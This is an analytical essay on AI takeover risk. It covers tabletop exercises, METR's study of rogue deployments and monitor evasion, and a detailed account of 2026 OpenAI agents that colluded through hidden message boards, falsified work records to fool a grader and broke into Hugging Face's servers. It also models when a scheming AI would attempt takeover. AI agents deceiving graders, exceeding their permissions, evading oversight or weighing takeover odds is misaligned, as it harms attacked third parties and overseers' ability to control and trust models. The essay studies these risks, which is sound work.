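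The AI researcher David Scott Krueger has described a tabletop exercise in Washington in which one AI system was enough to defeat the players, who included well-known AI researchers and former government officials. In the scenario, which was based on *AI 2027*, an AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players got the biggest warning they could have hoped for. They responded with an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most of the players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everybody else and find some way to expand its power.

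The exercise illustrates well how people can notice a danger, understand it and act on it, and still be too late. It is weaker evidence about what a rogue AI could do. The players judged that something so intelligent would probably get from a few computers to control of the world, by hacking, manipulating people or some method they hadn't thought of, but they did not work out the steps. Anyone who doubts that intelligence brings that much power can reject their verdict without disputing anything else in the story.

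The story is also less plausible because the most capable current models need many specialised processors to run at a useful speed, and an international shutdown would take most of those away. In the Sable story, even the copy that directs the others has 2,000 GPUs. An AI confined to a few ordinary computers might be able to store its weights but run only very slowly, or only as a smaller and weaker version of itself. This may not save the players, however, because they can't leave the world's servers unplugged indefinitely, and an AI that can wait needs only to survive until they turn the power back on.

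The players had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. Krueger thinks the outcome is less clear if other AIs are still running, but that to stop the rogue AI, they might need to be as intelligent and have nearly as much freedom to act. If people insisted on approving every simple step these AIs took while the rogue AI acted at superhuman speed, people might still lose.

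Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is more hopeful. If people solve alignment, their AIs can use any strategy that a rogue AI could use, so the side with more resources should usually win. Almost all computers and money would start on the human side, so one escaped copy would have poor odds. But this argument only works if people can trust their AIs to fight a war for them. Otherwise, they face Carlsmith's problem again, because any AIs strong enough to defeat the rogue one could also turn on people.

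A larger set of exercises suggests that governments might also have trouble getting as far as a shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that the research organisation RAND ran four times with a total of 50 people, about a third of them current or former US officials. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, they learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

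In the first half, the right response depended on who had attacked, and the two responses were incompatible. The players wanted to mobilise against China, particularly around Taiwan, if it was responsible, but to work with it at once to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. All four groups questioned whether the United States could carry out a large shutdown of the affected systems. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as the scenario supposed.

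Vermeer (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which examines three measures the United States might take quickly and alone. Detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But a strong enough pulse over just a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Shutting down the internet would cut off essential services, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete. Sending out a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one is speculative, and people might lose control of that AI too. These problems are a difficulty for Carlsmith's hope that narrower systems could do some of the guarding, although hunting a rogue AI is a much harder job than checking code.

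Both RAND studies start with an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer also assumes that it can survive without people to maintain its hardware, and he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. The studies therefore give strong reasons to stop a rogue AI early, but they offer little evidence of how likely one is to get that far. One reader of Carlsmith's essay complained more broadly that only careful study of real systems can tell us what they will do. The reader argued that somebody told decades ago that everyone would rely on an AI in their phone might have feared it could take over the world, yet nobody worries that Siri will coordinate to send people the wrong way to the grocery shop.

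### What current systems can do

The broadest study of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Starting one is roughly the first step in the Washington exercise.

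METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. Where progress was easy to check, the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. But they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth, and anticipating what an opponent would do, all of which a lone AI would need to take over.

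The agents' motives were also limited. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do, sometimes egregiously, but they did so to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power. This supports Barak's expectation that models with smaller aims will act on them early and that people will notice.

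METR also tested how likely the companies were to catch an agent that did try. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned AI, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitoring systems with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most capable models of the time had to reason in words to solve hard problems, which would have left similar notes, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to evade the monitors. The safeguards were of uneven quality, and much of the protection came from the models' need to reason in words.

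The evidence is strongly against a takeover by one AI acting alone in early 2026, but it is less reassuring about later models. METR studied systems from February and March, and expected larger and sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR's later paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

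People may also become worse at catching AIs. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, that their chains of thought are becoming a poorer guide to what they are thinking, and that their growing skill at hacking could help them destroy evidence. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, gave the same committee a similar warning on behalf of Apollo Research, which studies scheming. If they are right, METR's most comforting finding is the one most likely to stop being true, because it depended on models having to think in words that people could read.

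Google DeepMind has made a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. DeepMind claims that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own position, and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It uses test results to argue that the model lacks at least one of these. If the argument is sound, it applies to a conspiracy as well as a single system, because adding accomplices would not help an AI if none of them could hide anything.

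Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise DeepMind for publishing the argument but dispute its first half. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no case studies or detailed threat modelling to support this, and they offer two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change that nobody was trying to hide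 passed through the normal process into a very powerful system.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which includes losses above $1 billion from one incident. Knight Capital lost much less than that. Both examples were accidents. An AI that wanted to cause such a failure would have to make a harmful change look innocent to whoever checked it, which takes some stealth, though perhaps much less than DeepMind supposes. People could also recover from both disasters. The review therefore shows that one system could do serious damage without being good at hiding, but not that such a system could take over. METR's findings about stealth and strategy remain the better evidence on takeover.

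Barrett and colleagues also describe a way for one AI to help another without any agreement between them. A model working inside a company might weaken its safety systems, either because the model is misaligned or because employees rely on it too much and have stopped checking its work. A later, more capable model could then exploit the weakness. The earlier model doesn't have to care about its successors or even know that there will be any, so Barak's doubt that a model would sacrifice its own aims for its successors doesn't apply here.

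## The OpenAI agents that coordinated in 2026

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly found ways to communicate even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They shared test answers, and in July about 700 of them helped break into another company's computers. This case tests the premises about coordination, secrecy, slips and response better than any other known case, because many copies of a model acted together and people had several chances to notice and stop them.

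OpenAI published its account in a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR published an outside study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. On 4 September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described a related episode that neither report had mentioned. The researchers behind it worked with the Nightingale Collective and had no access to OpenAI's records.

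### From a missing file to a message board

The coordination began with tasks that agents could not finish. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. While trying for a long time to reach the documents, the agent left a file on an internal server that agents used to install software. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't open. It guessed that another agent might have a copy and left a note on the server asking for one. The next day, more agents found notes like this and began to write their own. OpenAI had given them all access to the server, so they didn't have to break into anything.

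Other agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, wrote about 18,000 posts on public websites, according to collusion.wiki. Most were on an old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents signed with 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), though one agent may have used several. Their task was to look up the answers to a timed series of questions, usually five, with long breaks in which they didn't know the next question. OpenAI allowed them to read the internet but not to write on it. From 24 May they posted useful links on the wiki, and from 16 June they wrote to each other directly, pooled their answers and shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

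The Nightingale researchers think these agents were a separate group from the ones that later attacked Hugging Face. If so, unauthorised coordination arose at least twice within a few weeks. There may have been more cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that independent researchers have found at least 12 other websites with similar activity by agents "seemingly built by OpenAI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that the agents on the wiki had a completely harmless task, so tests that ask agents to hack can't be the whole explanation for what happened in July.

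OpenAI's explanation is that it trains some agents to work in teams, and that this habit spread to tasks agents were supposed to do alone. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that unauthorised communication became more common over one training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack. Shared training therefore made many of the agents likely to look for other agents, and to answer when they found them, before they had made any plans together.

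It is hard to tell which habits agents picked up from each other and which they came up with separately. Agents on the July message board began their messages with "zz". Mowshowitz thinks the prefix came from the wiki, where an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and an agent had named a backup page "ZZZ" so that it would be deleted last. METR's more mundane explanation is that the server listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. METR also found that two agents invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently without contact.

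### A test that many agents could not pass

On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the server after an outage, which erased the messages on it. The next day, OpenAI resumed ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. On 8 July, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents might see it. Within three hours of that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it.

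Erasing the first board had achieved very little. The main model had trained during the weeks when that board existed, and its copies rebuilt one within about a day. Tens of thousands of copies were running, so only a very small share of them needed to have the idea. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The high share of agents on one model fits the evidence that copies of the same model find each other more easily than mixed groups do. But because OpenAI had trained that model to persist and collaborate, the case is weaker evidence about models without such training.

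The agents were trying to pass the test. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI, these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check the record of their work. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a strict grader would read this record and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record showed that it had already seen the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to make their cheating look honest by swapping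 the programs for easier ones, falsifying their records or interfering with the grader, none of which could have raised their scores.

According to the conspiracy objection, a large plot comes from a large ambition, and Barak in particular doubts that a model would care only about takeover. The July agents had a very small ambition. Their effort grew large because the tasks were impossible, the agents seldom gave up, and they were wrong about how OpenAI would grade them. Their fear of strict oversight led them to put more work into concealment rather than behave better.

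### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the grader worked. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found login credentials for Hugging Face that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Until then, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board had been taking part in the attack, but the share soon rose to more than 90 per cent.

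OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

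| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

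METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, so the exact figures may be wrong. But nothing in the list resembles a wish for lasting control over people, and no other evidence from the incident suggests that an agent sought to take over.

The third row should still worry people who study AI takeover. Two-thirds of these agents wanted access to other people's systems partly because such access is useful in general, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help with their own task. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers thought it might find useful records there and could also "help broader ecosystem". People often argue that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and in this case the goal of a good test score was enough to lead agents to seek it.

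### Recruits and abandoned runs

Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could work. On 9 July, an agent appeared with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over. The successor organised much of the work on deceiving the grader. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that started with the successor.

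The agents also developed rules that let them tell others to hold off, veto a plan, or claim ownership of a shared file. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Others overwrote each other's files or ignored requests to pause. METR could not determine how much of this coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, and it did not see them find a general way to deceive the grader.

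Some experiments, however, required a group. To learn what the grader did after a submission, an agent had to submit its answer, which ended its run. The successor assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part in a risky experiment, then tried to postpone it. Another agent told it that it was poisoned anyway, that the result would save hundreds of others, and to "please honor commit". The first agent hesitated over its remaining budget but apparently went through with the experiment. An agent with a very large budget also worried about ending its run early, until others urged it on and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

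Barak doubts that a model would give up its own aims for the sake of later models, but these agents gave up their runs for others, and some used the end of their budgets to pass on what they knew. METR also did not see agents free-riding on others' work, which is how one might expect an alliance of selfish copies to break down.

The volunteers often sacrificed little, though, because many of them believed they had already failed. METR also mentions one researcher's suggestion that agents may have mistaken messages on the board for instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. Giving up a hopeless test because another agent asks is very different from waiting through several generations of models for a chance to seize power. The case suggests that cooperation among copies is easier than Barak supposes, but it is weak evidence about whether they would wait that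 long.

### Refusals, a veto and no whistle-blower

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that had concluded it was part of the task. Most carried on with the attack, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because of the harm it might do. When a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as permission.

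METR describes one agent that refused to take part after it concluded that another agent was acting maliciously. OpenAI quotes a few more that declined, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

In another case, an agent found that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be a form of manipulation and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, 38148C, vetoed the email because it would involve a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Yet 38148C was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to read the company's files.

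None of the agents that objected told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what agents did and thought, and found between three and six agents that considered telling one. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few posted warnings on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

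Some instances of the same model objected to the July attack while others took part, so the agents were less uniform than one might expect of copies. But the objections didn't affect whether the attack stayed secret. Refusing couldn't stop the attack either, because it needed only some of the agents and there were hundreds to spare.

### Deceiving the grader and deceiving people

At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed an interest in falsifying the records of their actions. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7 per cent, contain false results, where the record shows one command but the agent had arranged for something else. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents' stated purpose was always to mislead the automated grader, and they did not seem interested in disguising their chains of thought, where they wrote openly about cheating.

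The agents in the July attack often considered how to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. On this evidence, the attack was not scheming, because the agents made little effort to appear aligned to the people responsible for them. The wiki agents may have been somewhat more deceptive, since Ars Technica reports that they shared possible ways to impersonate the site's moderators.

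These agents carried on for weeks even though they mostly did not hide from people, so the premise that plotters must hide their aims until they can win fails here. A false record meant to mislead a grader also misleads any person who reads it, and a model with worse aims could use the same technique.

The finding about deception is less certain than the numbers suggest. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period and could remove confidential information, although METR writes that nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely match ones METR had proposed in an earlier post. METR took no payment. It did not study how the behaviour arose in training, what happened after 13 July, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Its data covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents'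 activity on the main board.

The team also did not have time to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search them. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The team could not rule out that the model had lied, and a very skilful falsification might have left no trace. However, the agents wrote freely about hacking, cheating and stolen credentials, so it would be odd if they had kept quiet only about deceiving people.

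The wiki researchers can read the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so they base their account of the agents' motives on the posts alone.

### The events of 19 July

Many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all 11 that METR picked out as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but does not know what it was. Nobody is known to have stopped them on purpose. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

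By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 13 July they again gained administrator access to the server they had used as a message board. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents took control of the machine hosting the server and then of a whole group of research computers. They reached credentials for the services that store OpenAI's secrets and manage access to its cloud accounts, and they may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

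On the same day, in a separate test run, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access. This is very close to what the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had feared, since the earlier agents helped the later ones merely by leaving their tools behind.

### What people noticed

People saw signs of trouble long before the tests stopped.

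| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The agents continued |
| By 19 June | An administrator of the wiki was deleting the agents' pages | An agent made a backup page, and the posts continued |
| 21 June | Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI began to look at the wiki | The agents almost stopped posting there the next day |
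| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to test agents that were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' traffic made the server crash, and staff found signs of a break-in | OpenAI fixed the weakness, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the intruders out | Agents continued to attack OpenAI's network |
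| 19 to 20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff linked it to the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test |

The clearest failure was the response on 27 June, when staff knew that agents were using the server as a message board and moving through the network from it, but let the test continue. In July, responders found signs of a break-in, including a lasting user account that the agents had created without permission. They treated it as a security hole and dealt with it fairly quickly, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although others at OpenAI already knew about it.

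Agents on the wiki almost stopped posting the day after the first visits from OpenAI-linked addresses, so collusion.wiki infers that OpenAI had found them and probably intervened. Another 33 such addresses visited on 26 June, the day before the alert. If the inference is right, some people at OpenAI had already seen one large group of agents colluding when the on-call staff let a second group carry on. The visitor records can't show who these people were or whom they told.

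Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had affected its data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and Hugging Face recognised them. In the first hours of that day, OpenAI disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

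This case strongly supports the premise that imperfect systems slip up. The agents left tens of thousands of readable messages, crashed a server and set off alarms. The last premise, that people notice a slip and act on it in time, fails, mostly because people misunderstood what they saw. They noticed slips repeatedly but took them for technical faults or minor breaches of the rules. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. In July, the agents took less than four days to get from a new message board to administrator-level access at another company.

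A sceptic can fairly reply that OpenAI was hardly trying to catch the agents. It had systems that read agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of these systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the systems using what it learned from the investigation. But the agents wrote about their plans so openly that even a mediocre monitor should have caught some of them, and they could hardly have carried out a secret takeover against people who were watching for one.

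The agents also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. When OpenAI tested models with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These safeguards might have an even greater effect on a large group, since most of the July agents joined only after others had succeeded. But single agents made several of the crucial discoveries, including the credentials and the way into Hugging Face's files, so a much smaller group might also have got in, though probably more slowly.

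## Why the first takeover attempt might come too early

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted to pass a test. AIs that wanted to take over the world would have to decide when to try, and some would probably get the timing wrong. titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that such mistakes alone would spoil most secret plots. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets everybody killed. If many AIs are plotting, the first to attack will probably be the one that most overestimates its chances. When it fails, people will know that some AIs are trying to take over.

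The risk of a premature attempt is one of the better arguments for the conspiracy objection, because it applies even if no plotter leaks anything. It also gives another reason why having many plotters is a weakness, since a larger group is more likely to include one with poor judgment who acts too early.

### The hastiest of a thousand

titotal imagines 1,000 AIs that are secretly preparing to take over. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of winning, say 80 per cent, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is 10 years. The estimates are right on average and vary independently with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of them fall between 8 and 12.

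Most of these AIs are decent forecasters, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest estimate. In a group of 1,000 AIs, that estimate is usually more than three standard deviations below the average. When titotal ran the simulation many times, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years and never came close to 10 years.

Smaller groups contain fewer extreme estimates. With 10 AIs, the first attack most often came after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. titotal saw a decent chance of an on-time first attack only with three AIs. Each AI is as likely to guess above 10 years as below, so the chance that all of them wait at least that long is one in eight (0.5^3) with three AIs and about one in 1,000 with 10.

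In a second simulation, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. The preparation time an AI actually needs falls from 10 years for the earliest to one year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates of that time falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The early AIs are released first and make the largest errors, so one of them usually attacks before the more capable AIs can.

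titotal warns readers not to take the particular numbers seriously. The general result is more robust, as long as the AIs make their mistakes independently.

### If copies make the same mistake

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which matters here as much as it did for slips. Each AI's error in judging when to act can be split into a part that all the AIs share and a part of its own. The shared part makes the whole group act earlier or later, so only the individual part can make one AI much hastier than the rest.

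titotal did not simulate this case, so the figures below are a new calculation with the same 1,000 AIs, the same average and the same standard deviation. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. If the AIs share a fraction ρ of the variance in their estimates, the first attack therefore comes on average after 10 − 2 × 3.24 × √(1 − ρ) years.

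| Share of variance in common | Average time of first attack | Chance that it comes after 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 59 per cent | 5.8 years | 0.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 8.0 years | 14 per cent |

A thousand copies that share 90 per cent of the variance attack about as early, on average, as four independent AIs. The first attack is still usually premature, but a premature attack can succeed. Suppose the chance of winning rises steadily from zero to 80 per cent over 10 years. An attack after 3.5 years would then have a 28 per cent chance of success, and one after eight years would have a 64 per cent chance. Correlation between the copies could therefore delay the first attack until it is more likely to succeed than to fail and serve as a warning.

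The two higher values in the table come from an experiment on a much simpler task, making rough numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models. For the typical model, about 90 per cent of the variance in its errors was common to all its answers to the same question. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. When copies debated their answers over three rounds, the spread between them fell by 93 per cent, but the error they shared stayed the same. AIs that discussed a takeover plan might similarly talk their hastiest members out of attacking without getting better at judging when to attack.

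More capable models may also share errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. No model in these experiments was asked how long it would need to take over the world, so the 90 per cent case is plausible but unmeasured. But titotal's result relies on independence, which looks like a poor assumption for copies of one model.

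Estimates of this kind may also be wrong by a large factor rather than by a couple of years, which would strengthen titotal's argument. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment, single answers were off by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63 per cent of questions, depending on the model. If one standard deviation were a factor of two, the first of 1,000 independent AIs to attack would typically do so after about one year. Even if the AIs shared 90 per cent of the variance, the first attack would typically come after about five years.

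The AIs may also share a tendency to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models judge whether their own attempts at 100 hard programming tasks had succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident, putting its chance of success at 77 per cent on average but succeeding only 22 per cent of the time. When the models made predictions before starting, all three agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. If a similar bias made the AIs think on average that they needed six years instead of 10, the first attack would come after about four years, even if 90 per cent of the variance in their estimates was shared.

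A careful plotter would look for flaws in its plan first. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for problems before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points, but the models also agreed much less often. Careful planning could therefore make the average AI more realistic but also bring back some of the variation that produces an outlier that acts too early.

Experience might also make an AI more cautious. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. All the models overestimated themselves, but some, including Anthropic's Sonnet models, became much choosier after losing money. An AI could learn from small break-ins in the same way. But it can't practise a takeover, and every small break-in gives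 people another chance to catch it.

### Why an AI might act on poor odds

An AI might attack too early because it misjudges its chances, but one that judges them correctly might also attack early if it expects them to get worse.

Carlsmith describes when this would be rational in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). The AI must be able to plan and to stick to its plan, it must care about what happens in the world, and its concern must reach far enough ahead for a takeover to pay off. It then compares its best plan for takeover with the best thing it could do without one. The comparison depends on five factors:

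- how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover
- how much it wants what a takeover would bring
- how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how bad it would find a failed attempt

Let N be the value to the AI of not trying, S the value of a successful takeover minus how much the AI objects to the means, and F the value of failure. If S is greater than F, the AI should try when its chance of success is above (N − F) / (S − F). Expecting retraining lowers N and therefore the threshold, as in the earlier example.

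An AI that wants only to take over also has to compare attacking now with attacking later. Suppose it would need 10 years to reach an 80 per cent chance of success, as in titotal's simulation, but each year there is a 20 per cent risk that its developer replaces it or changes its aims, or that a stronger rival defeats it. It would have an 11 per cent chance of lasting 10 years (0.8^10), so waiting would give it only about a 9 per cent chance of success. If it can attack only now or in 10 years, it should attack now if its current chance is above 9 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, waiting would give it a 65 per cent chance.

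Companies replace their models often, so an AI might know that a takeover attempt will probably fail and still have no better opportunity. This makes titotal's conclusion less dependent on AIs foolishly overestimating their chances. A thousand copies could all reason this way, and the correlation between their decisions would then not delay the first attack. The argument is weaker if an AI expects its successors to share its aims, because it would then lose little by being replaced.

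### Why it might wait instead

Many of the same considerations can also keep an AI from attempting a takeover. In a story from Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, a company uses a misaligned model called CoCo-Q in 2028 to automate its software engineering. CoCo-Q wants to take over but knows it is too weak. It finds security holes in the data centre, but none that would get it far enough to justify the risk of being caught. So it mostly does its job, quietly sabotages some safety research, and never attempts a takeover. Nine months later, the company starts using a stronger misaligned model, which eventually takes over.

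The story is invented, but it is a serious challenge to titotal's argument because CoCo-Q expects to become obsolete and people still get no warning. Carlsmith's framework explains how this could happen. Suppose CoCo-Q values a successful takeover at 100 and failure at zero, and has a 0.5 per cent chance of winning, so an attempt is worth 0.5 to it. It will stay quiet if it values the alternative more than that, even if the alternative is only a small chance that its sabotage will help a later model with similar aims. An AI may therefore be most likely to attack when its odds are poor but not hopeless.

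An AI would need an even higher chance of success to attempt a takeover if its prospects under human control were acceptable or if it strongly disliked failure. If CoCo-Q valued ordinary service at 20 and failure at −100, it would need a 60 per cent chance of success before it tried.

A patient AI also has reason to wait, because it loses nothing if success comes later. But extreme impatience can rule out takeover. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with 10 minutes to finish a coding task. More computing power might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to hack into other machines to get it. The AIs most likely to attack early are somewhere in between, with aims that last long enough to make takeover useful but not long enough to allow a long wait.

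An AI's attitude to risk also affects whether it would attempt a takeover. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, and then paying them for their work. If an AI had a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and cared equally about every unit of resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it loyal. With the strongly risk-averse preferences that Forethought uses as its main example, the same AI would settle for about $394, or 10 cents a day, even if it thought there was only a 51 per cent chance that people would pay.

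The offer works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than victory, so it would not restrain an AI that was almost certain it would win. No one yet knows how reliably developers could train this attitude. Barkan and colleagues found that models were somewhat averse to risk and that their choices were roughly rational given their inflated estimates of success. But each bet was worth a dollar, far below the stakes of a takeover.

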